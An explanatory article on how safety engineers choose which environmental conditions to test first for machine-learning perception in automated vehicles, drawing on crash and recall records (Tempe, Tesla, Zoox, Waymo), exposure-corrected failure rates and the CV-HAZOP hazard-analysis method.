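# Choosing which conditions to test first in machine-learning perception: past malfunctions, expert judgement and data

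## What a context dimension is and why tests must be chosen

An automated vehicle's perception component turns sensor readings into a description of what is around the vehicle. Such components typically rely on machine learning, and their error rates change with weather, light, road layout and the objects in view. These conditions combine in far more ways than any test programme can try, so safety engineers have to decide which conditions to test first and how much to test each one. They often have to decide before they have measured the particular model, and can revise the choice after seeing test results and reports from the field. The same problem arises for trains and aircraft, though much of the vocabulary comes from road vehicles.

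### What perception does and how it fails

*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) describes how automated vehicles usually perceive their surroundings. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) send raw data to perception software, which combines the data into a list of objects, each with properties such as position, speed and class ("pedestrian", "cyclist"). The planning software uses this list to choose the vehicle's path, so a pedestrian missing from the list has no influence on the path.

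The list can be wrong in several ways. The software may underestimate a car's speed or label a pedestrian as a cyclist. More basic are errors about whether an object exists at all: a false negative is a real object that the system misses, and a false positive is a ghost object that it reports where there is nothing. Both can be dangerous, since a ghost object can make a car brake hard in front of following traffic. Missed objects have a natural rate, because a tester can count how many objects there were to find:

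false-negative rate = missed objects ÷ (missed objects + detected objects)

A detector that misses 40 of 1,000 pedestrians has a false-negative rate of 4 per cent. Papers often report the complement, recall, which here is 96 per cent. Computing either figure requires a reference, often labels that people have drawn on recorded images. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that poor labels can make a network look better or worse than it is.

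When conventional software fails a test, a programmer can find and correct the faulty line. Wiesbrock (2026) explains in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that a neural network has no such line, because training sets a multitude of parameters whose individual meanings nobody knows, and that some errors will always remain. An engineer therefore learns little from one missed pedestrian, and needs to know how often the network misses pedestrians and under which conditions it does so more often.

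### From the operational design domain to situations

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the set of conditions in which developers intend a system to work. For a motorway pilot, it might consist of divided roads, any time of day, rain but not snow, and speeds up to 130 km/h. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the term began in the car industry and that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency now applies a similar definition to any AI-based system. It also reports that domain experts traditionally draw up the ODD by hand early in development, and that the result is often incomplete for complex systems.

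Engineers break the ODD into context dimensions, which are variables of the environment or scene, each with a finite set of values, such as rain (yes, no) or time of day (day, dusk, night). They are also called parameters, factors or scenario labels. A situation combines one value from each dimension, such as rain, night and urban road. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) defines the set of all situations as the Cartesian product S = C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₖ, where C₁, …, Cₖ are the sets of values of the k dimensions.

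Candidate dimensions are easy to find. The taxonomy in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) groups them into scenery (junctions, lanes, signs, road surface), environmental conditions (rainfall, snowfall, wind, particles in the air, illumination) and dynamic elements (other traffic and the vehicle itself). ISO leaves the level of detail to whoever writes the ODD, and acknowledges that no practical definition will cover everything a vehicle can meet where it operates.

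Many of the reasons for testing these conditions fall under safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns weaknesses in a design that works as built. SOTIF covers a working camera whose software mistakes a road sign for a car, while an older standard, ISO 26262, covers a camera with a broken cable. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards caused by such weaknesses.

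The same standard (ISO, 2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a system reaction and so contributes to hazardous behaviour. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of a network whose training data did not include a certain kind of stop sign. When the vehicle meets such a sign, which is the triggering condition, the network fails to recognise it and the vehicle does not stop. If the network instead mistakes the sign for a different one that also requires a stop, its output is wrong but no hazard follows.

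Rain is a context dimension whatever the system. Whether rain is also a triggering condition depends on the system, since one network may lose pedestrians among the reflections on wet asphalt and another may not. ISO speaks of a "potential triggering condition" until somebody has established the effect. Much of the work of setting test priorities consists of guessing which dimensions contain triggering conditions for a model that nobody has yet tested thoroughly. The evidence that settles such guesses includes malfunctions: observed cases in which the perception output was wrong in a way that matters for safety, whether or not anyone came to harm. (In ISO 26262 the word has a narrower sense and refers to faults in electrical and electronic systems.)

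### How quickly situations multiply

Two dimensions, rain (yes or no) and wind (low or high), give four situations. Adding day or night gives eight. Each new dimension multiplies the total by its number of values. Ten dimensions with four values each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 situations, and Herd and colleagues expect a realistic ODD to have dozens of dimensions.

A tester who wants to be 95 per cent sure that a detector misses fewer than 1 per cent of pedestrians in a given situation needs about 300 pedestrians, even if the detector misses none of them. This is because a detector with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would still get through 299 independent trials without a miss about 5 per cent of the time (0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.05). Eight situations therefore need about 2,400 pedestrians, which is a modest data set, while the million situations need about 315 million. BDD100K, the public collection of driving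 images on which Herd and colleagues tested a detector, has 100,000 annotated images, fewer than one for every ten situations.

Some combinations cannot occur, such as heavy snow at 30 °C. Christensen and colleagues distinguish an ODD's taxonomy, which lists its parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which describes how the parameters constrain one another. Removing the impossible combinations could still leave many to test. If 99 per cent of the million were impossible, more than 10,000 would remain, and testing each with 300 pedestrians would still require over three million pedestrians. The ontology is also hard to write. Christensen and colleagues consider some interconnections, such as those that depend on weather, almost impossible to define beforehand.

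The number of possible scenes grows as the description becomes more detailed. To be useful for a camera, a description of an intersection has to include lighting and the colour and texture of objects, and Abrecht and colleagues observe that at the level of single pixels the possibilities are practically infinite. Any list of dimensions is therefore a coarse summary, and two images from the same situation can differ a good deal.

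### Why one average score is not enough

An engineer might hope to get round all this by testing on one large mixed collection of images and reporting a single rate. Suppose, to take an invented example, that a detector meets 1,000 pedestrians:

| Situation | Pedestrians present | Missed | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 700 | 14 | 2% |
| Day, rain | 180 | 9 | 5% |
| Night, dry | 100 | 7 | 7% |
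| Night, rain | 20 | 10 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |

The detector misses half of the 20 pedestrians who appear on rainy nights, yet its overall false-negative rate is 4 per cent. Without those 20 pedestrians the rate would be 3.1 per cent, and few people would be alarmed by the difference. Sorting the results by one dimension at a time does not help much either. A slice is the subset of test data that shares given values on one or more dimensions. The slice "rain" has a false-negative rate of 9.5 per cent (19 of 200), and the slice "night" has a rate of 14.2 per cent (17 of 120). An engineer who looked only at these two slices would conclude that the detector is somewhat weaker in rain and somewhat weaker at night, and would not suspect a rate of 50 per cent on rainy nights.

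The arithmetic is general. Let w(s) be the share of test objects that come from situation s, and f(s) the false-negative rate there. The overall rate is then

F = Σ w(s) · f(s), summed over all situations.

A situation with a small share adds little to F, however badly the detector does in it. The rainy nights add 0.02 × 0.5, or one percentage point. The same pattern appears in a real detector tested by Herd and colleagues, which found 65 per cent of the people in the images overall but only 5 of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Twenty-two people are too few to give a firm rate. Because the situation is rare, it barely affects the average and the tester has little evidence about it.

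The formula also implies that the score depends on both the detector and the mix of test cases. Wiesbrock gives the example of a classifier that correctly classifies 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its measured accuracy is 94 per cent on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs, 86 per cent with those numbers reversed, and 90.7 per cent with the actual ratio in Germany, roughly three dogs to four cats. He concludes that a test set should be representative, with each situation present in proportion to how often it occurs in use. The operational profile is the set of probabilities with which situations occur in use.

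Representative tests are the right way to estimate performance in use, but they don't account for severity, which matters for safety. Abrecht and colleagues treat risk as the product of severity and exposure, meaning how much operation takes place under a condition, and they note that rare events with grave consequences can matter as much as frequent mild ones. They call for test sets and slices that need not follow the natural proportions. Testers can meet both demands if they keep the results for each situation separate. An engineer can test 400 pedestrians on rainy nights instead of 20, obtain a much more precise rate, and still weight it by 0.02 when computing the overall figure. Wiesbrock says that his two testers could have reached 90.7 per cent by weighting their results. However, weighting cannot supply a rate for a situation that was never tested.

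### The decisions behind "prioritising"

Prioritising conditions can mean deciding which dimensions to list, which values to distinguish within a dimension, or how many tests to run for each situation.

The hardest mistake to notice is leaving a dimension off the list. Herd and colleagues mention dark clothing at night as a condition in which misses may cluster. If clothing is not on the list, those misses are spread across all the night situations, and each looks slightly worse for no visible reason. Running more night tests will not reveal the cause, because nobody has recorded what the pedestrians wore. Yet engineers cannot list everything that might matter, because each yes-or-no dimension they add doubles the number of situations.

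Choosing the values within a single dimension involves a similar trade-off. Rain is a continuous quantity, measured in millimetres per hour, but a tester can divide it into two values or four (none, light, moderate, heavy). Herd and colleagues assume that the probability of failure is roughly constant within a situation. If a detector misses 3 per cent of pedestrians in drizzle and 30 per cent in a downpour, the single value "rain" breaks that assumption, and the averaging problem returns within the situation. Using four values instead of two reduces the problem, but it doubles the number of situations and halves the average number of tests for each. The boundaries between values also need care. Christensen and colleagues give 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. as an example of a night scenario, but in a northern June those hours include much daylight. A tester studying how a camera performs in darkness would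 do better to divide the data by measured illumination.

Suppose a team has a budget for 4,000 labelled pedestrians across the four situations in the table, and the table's proportions match real use. Equal shares give 1,000 to each situation. Shares in proportion to use give 2,800, 720, 400 and 80. The team could estimate a miss rate near 50 per cent to within about 11 percentage points with 80 pedestrians, and to within about 3 with 1,000. It could instead spend most of the budget on situations where harm would be most serious or evidence is most limited. A team can revise the allocation after every round of tests. Changing the list of dimensions takes more work, because someone has to label the old data with the new variable.

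Engineers differ over how to choose which conditions to test first. Some start with past malfunctions, reasoning that conditions in which earlier systems failed are likely to cause problems for new ones. Others start with experts, who can reason about sensors and hazards before anything has gone wrong. Advocates of even coverage prefer not to rank dimensions and spread their tests across combinations, for instance by pairwise coverage, which counts how many pairs of values from different dimensions appear in at least one test. Engineers can also run the model on labelled data and test further in the slices where it does worst. In practice, they mix these approaches. ISO, for example, lists technical reviews and test cases with high coverage of relevant scenarios among the measures for verification and validation, and adds field monitoring of incidents once the vehicles are on the road.

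## Starting from past malfunctions

An engineer who starts from past malfunctions knows that every condition on the list has caused a failure at least once. Conditions chosen on an expert's suspicion or by spreading tests evenly may never have caused one. Each malfunction also gives the engineer a specific combination of light, road and objects to start from.

Records can also reveal conditions that nobody had thought to list. In May 2025 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, filed a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), a vehicle that is stationary or moving at less than 0.5 m/s may in rare cases lose track of a person lying on the ground right beside it and drive off. Describing this failure requires the person's posture, their position relative to the vehicle,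 and the vehicle's speed. A list of weather, lighting and road types could easily leave out posture and position.

### The principle of defect-based testing

Developers of conventional software have long used records of past bugs to predict which parts of a program contain more bugs, and they test those parts hardest. In *Defect-based testing*, Pretschner (2017) states the underlying principle that a good test case reveals potential defects at reasonable cost. By this standard, a test can be good even if the system passes it, provided the engineer had a reason to suspect a defect there, but an engineer learns little from a test that nearly every system would pass.

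*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) explains the method. Engineers first define defect classes, which are kinds of deviation from the specified behaviour, such as division by zero. For each class they build a defect model, which separates inputs that lead to wrong behaviour from those that don't. A fitness function then scores candidate tests by how well they reveal errors. For a perception component, the false-negative rate can serve as the fitness function, so new test images are useful if adding them raises the measured rate. Sahu and Carlan recommend the method where random testing finds too few defects, and consider it most efficient where defects recur. Their trials begin with measures of data quality, but incident records are another natural source of recurring defects.

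A perception defect rarely has a boundary as sharp as "the divisor is zero". The nearest equivalent is a condition under which the false-negative rate rises, such as a low sun ahead of the camera.

The choice of which condition to test first also depends on how long each test takes. Suppose two earlier systems missed pedestrians in low sun, and a team estimates a 30 per cent chance that its new model has the same weakness. Collecting and labelling enough pedestrians in low sun would take 60 hours. The team estimates a 1 per cent chance of a weakness in strong wind, and that test would take 20 hours. Testing low sun would reveal an expected 0.5 defects per 100 hours of work, compared with 0.05 for wind, so low sun comes first even though the test takes three times as long. The calculation's weak point is the 30 per cent estimate, which depends on how well old failures predict new ones.

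### The available records

Crash investigations contain the most detail. After an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's sensor data for the whole trip and examined the street lighting, road layout and lines of sight. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), appeared 20 months after the crash. Such investigations are slow and rare, and agencies choose cases mainly for their severity, so they seldom investigate when a car fails to detect a pedestrian but does not harm them.

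Regulators' databases cover more events in less detail. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. The reports omit near misses and don't include how far vehicles drove safely in the same conditions. Public collections based on news stories can have even less detail. The summary in OECD's *Zoox Recalls Self-Driving Cars After Smoke Detection Failure at Emergency Scene* (2026), labelled "AI generated", mentions heavy smoke and a fire scene but not the time of day, road type or density of smoke, so a tester could not rebuild the scene from it.

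A disengagement occurs when a human driver takes over from the automation, or the automation hands back control. For years California required companies testing automated vehicles to report these events annually. The contents of these reports depend on when drivers choose to intervene. According to the NTSB, Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which owned the Tempe car, expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not when the system misclassified an object. Most classification errors would therefore have produced no disengagement. An operator who isn't watching doesn't intervene either, and the operator in Tempe took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

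A developer's own logs are the largest source and include errors that did no harm, but they also miss some errors. A log of detected objects has no entry for a pedestrian the system never detected, so someone has to find that pedestrian by labelling the video or comparing sensors. Even crashes can be hard to find in a developer's data. In an investigation of Tesla, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that limitations in the company's internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying relevant crashes uniformly.

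### From an incident report to a context dimension

An engineer can derive a context dimension from an incident report in five steps: describe the scene, find the perception error, propose a condition that could have caused it, look for a matched scene without that condition, and add the dimension or value to the list. The Tempe crash is a good practice case because the obvious explanation is probably incomplete.

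The crash happened at 9:58 p.m. on a dry, straight road with street lighting. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). A woman in a dark coat was pushing a bicycle across the road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The bicycle had no side reflectors, and a brick pattern on the central reservation looked like a footpath. At this stage the engineer should write down all these details, since any of them might matter.

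The perception error comes next. NTSB investigators reconstructed what the system made of the woman as the car approached:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
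| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, at a distance of about 350 feet (107 metres), so this was no false negative. A tester who counted only missed objects would have scored it as a success. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not work out that she was crossing. By the time it recognised an emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, avoiding her required harder braking than its design allowed. The software then held off braking for a further second, a delay that Uber had introduced for fear of false alarms. (NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to monitor the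 road while distracted by her phone, and named Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors.)

Darkness may have contributed, since the car's forward camera showed the pedestrian only about two seconds before impact. However, lidar emits its own light, and the lidar data produced most of the changing classifications. Four nights later, in the same lighting, a police officer driving the car slowly towards the site could see a colleague in dark clothes from 637 feet (194 metres), though that test measured human eyesight. NTSB attributed the failure to classify the pedestrian to where she crossed, because there was no crosswalk there and Uber had not designed the system to consider people who cross elsewhere. The bicycle is a third possible factor, since the system repeatedly classified her and the bicycle as a bicycle or a vehicle.

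To tell whether darkness, the crossing place or the bicycle caused the failure, an engineer would need scenes that differ in only one of them, for example the same woman and bicycle on a crosswalk at night. The NTSB report describes no such runs with the software that was in the car, but it does describe two other simulations. Volvo, which built the car, varied the pedestrian's speed and crossing angle in 20 simulations to test its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had switched off. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to under 10 mph before impact in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so these results have no bearing on perception errors. Uber replayed the crash with its software of September 2018, which could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk and kept an object's history after reclassifying it. This version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds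 before the original impact and braked in time. Because Uber changed the software in several ways and kept the scene the same, the replay is evidence that the changes worked, but it does not show which condition caused the original failure.

Occasionally an incident includes a similar scene that the system handled correctly. Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* describes a collision involving a robotaxi from Alphabet's Waymo. The robotaxi correctly stopped for a police officer directing traffic by hand. Crossing vehicles then hid the officer from view, and once the junction ahead had cleared, the robotaxi drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The officer and the junction were the same before and after, so the blocked view is a strong candidate for the cause. A tester could add a dimension for the traffic officer with the values "absent", "visible" and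 "temporarily hidden".

For Tempe, the new dimension would be the crossing place, with the values "crosswalk" and "elsewhere". A second dimension might record what a pedestrian is pushing or carrying. Neither would have followed from Uber's description of its test domain, which limited speed, road type, weather and road surface. But Uber trained its operators to watch for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered such pedestrians routinely. Asking the operators could have identified this condition before the crash.

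Ryan and McDermid (2024), in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, cite the same crash in arguing that a more detailed human description of the operating conditions will at best fill a few more gaps, because a network represents the world in a fundamentally different way from people. The repair after Tempe is weak evidence against this view. Engineers could name the missing crossing behaviour because it belonged to the rules for predicting paths, whereas a weakness inside a trained network may not match any condition that a person would think to name.

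### Several crashes under one heading: Tesla in reduced visibility

In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a camera-only driver-assistance system, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which could lead to a recall, according to Transport Topics. S&P Global's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues* reported that the investigation had grown from 2.4 million to 3.2 million vehicles.

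By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its summary describes two kinds of error. In further crashes that emerged from Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Separate software, meant to warn the driver when camera images become too poor, failed to recognise the problem or warned too late. A test programme would need to measure both errors, using the false-negative rate for vehicles ahead and the time between a warning and the moment the driver must act.

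The conditions NHTSA names are glare and airborne obscurants, such as fog or dust. ISO's taxonomy already includes illumination and airborne particles, so these crashes are a reason to test these dimensions earlier and choose their values carefully. "Reduced visibility" would be too broad a value, because glare overwhelms part of an image while fog weakens contrast, especially for distant objects. Tesla has claimed that a new way of processing camera signals removes the effect of glare. If so, average performance across all poor visibility would improve even if performance in fog had not changed. Tesla's own analysis suggests that an update to the warning software might have affected three of the nine crashes.

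The nine crashes cannot show that poor visibility makes a crash more likely, because the agency was looking for crashes that happened in poor visibility. The evidence against glare and fog comes from the details of individual crashes, in which cameras lost sight of something that was there. To measure the size of the effect, a tester would need data from comparable drives in good visibility, which the summary does not include.

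### Separating perception failures from bad decisions

Recalls of driverless services are a growing source of information about malfunctions, but many of them have little to do with perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), on Waymo's May 2026 recall over flooded roads, described vehicles that detected water they might be unable to cross and slowed down but did not stop. More test images of water would not address that fault.

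A Zoox recall in July 2026 is a clearer case of failed perception. On 20 June an unoccupied robotaxi drove into heavy smoke at a fire in Las Vegas. Firefighters had not yet put out cones, and the smoke hid the scene, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke*. The vehicle braked hard, tried to steer away and stopped, and nobody was hurt. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the recall covered all 105 vehicles in the fleet. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, particularly at active emergency scenes. Zoox's update enabled the vehicles to detect such smoke "in certain situations", according to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*. The corresponding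 change to a test plan is to add the value "heavy smoke" to the airborne-particles dimension.

Other filings leave the cause unclear. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 13 events in which Waymo vehicles entered motorway construction zones. In six events in Phoenix, the vehicles did not recognise signs closing a ramp, which suggests a perception fault. In the other seven, in the San Francisco Bay Area, vehicles drove between cones because the system gave too much weight to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. An engineer with access to the logs could check whether the cones appeared in the object list. If they did, the fault lay in planning. Outsiders have only the filing, so they cannot tell how many of the seven belong in a perception test plan.

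### Correcting for exposure

Once a developer has collected enough malfunctions to count, the most common condition in the record will often be the most common condition on the road. Suppose a fleet's logs contain 100 missed pedestrians, 60 of them in dry daylight and 15 in rain at night. A simple count puts dry daylight first. But 90 per cent of the driving took place in dry daylight and only 3 per cent in rain at night:

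| Condition | Misses | Share of driving | Misses per 1% of driving | Compared with dry daylight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry daylight | 60 | 90% | 0.67 | 1 |
| Rain at night | 15 | 3% | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| Everything else | 25 | 7% | 3.6 | 5.4 |

Dividing the misses by the exposure gives a rate, and the rate in rain at night is 7.5 times the rate in dry daylight. In general, if m(s) is the share of misses in situation s and e(s) is the share of exposure, then

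relative rate R(s) = m(s) ÷ e(s),

where 1 means average for the fleet. Here R is 0.67 for dry daylight and 5 for rain at night. The exposure has to come from the same vehicles, period and software version as the misses.

The choice of unit can change the answer. The table uses the amount of driving, but calculating a false-negative rate requires the number of pedestrians present. If people stay indoors on rainy nights, the fleet might encounter only 1.5 per cent of its pedestrians then, and 95 per cent in dry daylight. The ratio would then be (15 ÷ 1.5) ÷ (60 ÷ 95), or nearly 16. The Tempe site shows that many trips need not mean many chances to detect a pedestrian. Uber's cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times. On the stretch where the crash happened, the city counted 66 pedestrians in 24 hours, compared with average northbound traffic of 16,800 vehicles a day, and the NTSB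 suspected that a nearby musical event had inflated the pedestrian count.

A condition with a high miss rate isn't necessarily the most urgent to fix. Halving the rate in dry daylight would prevent 30 of the 100 misses, twice as many as eliminating every miss in rain at night. The rate shows where the system is weak and where misses would increase if the service expanded. At the same rate, twice as many rainy nights would raise the 15 misses to 30.

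### Reporting bias, small counts and repaired failures

The exposure correction assumes that a miss is equally likely to be recorded in every condition. Suppose staff review most rainy-night drives and find 80 per cent of the misses, but find only 20 per cent of those in dry daylight. The 15 misses recorded on rainy nights then represent about 19 real ones, the 60 recorded in dry daylight represent 300, and the true ratio of rates is 1.9 instead of 7.5. Public records have similar gaps. None of the nine crashes in the Tesla investigation came from an owner's complaint, and NHTSA believes that Tesla's data problems could have led to under-reporting. In a June 2026 letter that drew on a Reuters investigation, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) alleged dangerous gaps in the regulator's collection of safety data on automated vehicles. Restrictions on use also create gaps. Uber did not test in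 heavy rain or snow, so its logs could contain no failures in those conditions.

A developer can measure this bias by labelling a random sample of drives from each condition and checking how many of the misses were already in the record. Outsiders cannot do this, but they can still use public reports to propose conditions, since one credible report is enough for that, and use tests to estimate rates.

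Small counts are a problem even when reporting is perfect. If misses occur independently, counts of 15 and 60 give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 4 to 13 for the true ratio. With counts of 3 and 12, the ratio is still 7.5, but the interval widens to roughly 2 to 27. The Next Web quotes Zoox as calling the smoke incident "the only event of this kind". One event is compatible with a long-run average of 0.03 to 5.6 events over the same amount of driving, which is too wide a range for any ranking.

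Pooling the records of several companies gives larger counts. According to The Next Web, the head of NHTSA has complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency services, including failures to recognise smoke and flares. A pattern across companies makes it less likely that trouble with smoke is peculiar to Zoox's software. But pooled counts mix different sensors and models, so they are better evidence for testing smoke early than for any particular failure rate.

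A short record without failures is a poor reason to move a condition down the list, although past malfunctions can justify moving one up. Before the Tempe crash, Uber had recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, and in none had the test car struck a pedestrian. A team that ranked conditions by these counts would have put rear-end collisions at the top and might have left pedestrians out altogether.

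Waymo's experience suggests that repairs need testing too, even though some tests based on old malfunctions could waste money on problems developers have already solved. All its affected vehicles had the software remedy for construction zones by 29 June 2026. According to Tiền Phong, eight of its robotaxis then entered closed motorway lanes between 1 October and 6 November after failing to recognise closures marked by cones, patrol cars or work vehicles. Waymo tightened its operating restrictions on 6 November, but three more robotaxis entered closed lanes on 9 November. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that California barred the company's vehicles from motorways and that Waymo issued a new recall.

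School buses raise a similar question, though the fault may lie more in decisions than in perception. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes Waymo vehicles that had stopped, or were stopping, for a bus and then set off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that most of the incidents came after the remedy. A larger fleet driving for more months could produce more incidents even at a lower rate, so to judge the repair, investigators need to know how many stopped buses the vehicles met before and after it.

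A developer can guard against failed repairs by keeping a small, fixed set of tests for each repaired failure and running it on every new software version. These tests use fairly little of the testing budget, so more of it can go to similar conditions that the repair may not have fixed. After the Zoox recall, these conditions would include thin smoke, steam and dust, as well as heavy smoke with no emergency vehicles in sight.

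## Starting from expert hazard analysis

A record of malfunctions begins only when something has gone wrong. Experts can start earlier, because they know the physics of the sensors. Fog, for example, reduces the contrast between an object and its background with distance, roughly as

C = C₀ · e^(−βd),

where C₀ is the contrast in clear air, d is the distance and β grows with the density of the fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast remains, so β is about 3 divided by the visibility. With a visibility of 100 metres, a pedestrian 50 metres from the camera keeps only about 22 per cent of the contrast. An engineer who knows this can put fog on a test plan before a prototype has driven anywhere, and can also suggest which distances to test.

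Experts can also identify hazards in conditions where earlier vehicles did not drive. Uber did not test in heavy rain, but an optical engineer could still have explained how raindrops on a lens affect an image. Experts can assess a new type of sensor too, even though it may have no failure record.

The drawback is that people tend to name the dangers that come to mind first. Safety engineers use structured procedures to get past these.

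### How CV-HAZOP works

Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP) comes from the chemical industry. Analysts divide a plant into parts, list the parameters of each part, such as flow or pressure, and combine every parameter with guide words such as "more", "less" and "no". They then consider what a deviation such as "no flow" would mean and what it would lead to.

In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna applied HAZOP to computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. They also considered two other common methods. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the ways each component can fail, and fault tree analysis starts from a bad outcome, such as hitting the car in front, and works back to its causes. They chose HAZOP because it works for systems that analysts know little about at the outset, and because its guide words give people ideas.

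Analysts treat vision as a flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, meets objects and reaches the camera, which turns it into data for an algorithm. A hazard is anything that causes information to be lost or distorted along the way. Analysts record each hazard where it first arises, using seven locations: light sources, the medium, a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, its electronics, and the algorithm.

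Each location has its own parameters, 52 in all. Those of the medium are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties (such as polarisation) and particles. There are 17 guide words. Seven are standard in any HAZOP ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse", "other than"). The group added or adapted five about space, such as "close/remote", and five about time, such as "faster/slower". Combining every parameter with every guide word gives 52 × 17 = 884 prompts. These five entries come from the original list and a later version for stereo cameras:

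| Location | Parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Resulting hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source | Intensity | More | Light is stronger than expected | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Medium | Transparency | Less | Air is optically thicker than expected | Fog or haze hides distant objects |
| Object | Texture | No | Object has no texture | Algorithm finds no reliable matches |
| Objects | Positions | Spatial periodic | Objects stand in a regular pattern | Algorithm confuses one object with another |
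| Camera electronics | Exposure | Less | Exposure is shorter than expected | Details disappear in dark areas |

The third row shows how a guide word leads to a test image. An analyst combines "no" with the texture of an object, records that the surface has no pattern, and works out how this affects the algorithm. Stereo matching estimates distance by finding the same point in the images of two cameras mounted side by side. On a bare white wall, every patch looks like its neighbours, so the algorithm can't tell which patch in the left image matches which in the right. The analyst then searches the test data for an image with such a surface and outlines the surface. If there is no such image, the entry serves as an informal specification for making one.

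Making the list took a year. The paper's four authors thank six other people for extensive contributions. Several contributors worked through the same combinations separately and then compared results, with at least three of the authors covering each location. They found no hazards for some combinations and several for others, and the final list has 947 entries.

Heavy smoke was the condition behind Zoox's recall of July 2026. An analyst working through the medium's transparency and particles could have identified it eleven years earlier. This is the strongest argument for the method, but it relies on hindsight, because smoke would have been one entry among hundreds.

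### Checking the list on stereo cameras

Zendel and his colleagues checked their list on stereo matching. The algorithm measures disparity, the shift of a point between the left and right images, and converts it into distance:

distance = f · B ÷ disparity,

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the spacing of the cameras. With f = 700 pixels and B = 0.5 metres, a disparity of 10 pixels corresponds to 35 metres. An error of 2 pixels would turn this into 29 or 44 metres. In the check, a pixel counted as wrong if its disparity was off by more than 2 pixels or if the algorithm returned no value.

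Six vision experts, some of them new to the list, judged that 552 of its 947 entries did not apply to this task and that 106 could not be checked from existing images alone. They then looked for the remaining 289 hazards in three public data sets. Middlebury 2006 and Middlebury 2014 show indoor scenes, and KITTI shows roads recorded from a car.

| Data set | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
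|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI | 194 | 76 | 26% |

Most of the hazards found in the three data sets involved overexposure, underexposure, lack of texture or one object hiding another. Many effects of the medium, of the sensor and of several light sources acting together did not appear in any of the data sets.

The group then ran six stereo algorithms and compared the share of wrong pixels in the outlined hazard areas with the share in the whole data set. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) reprints the fuller journal version of the results. Across the 18 combinations of algorithm and data set, the error rate in the hazard areas was between 1.07 and 2.31 times the overall rate, with a median of about 1.6.

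Small patches might be harder than whole images for reasons unrelated to hazards, so the group also placed 100 patches of the same size at random positions for each outline. These random patches were no harder than the images as a whole. The group compared hazard areas with random patches using a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences for each image by size and checks whether the large ones are mostly in the same direction. Hazard areas were significantly harder at the 5 per cent level for five of the six algorithms. The sixth, one of the more complex algorithms, showed the same tendency, but the difference was not significant.

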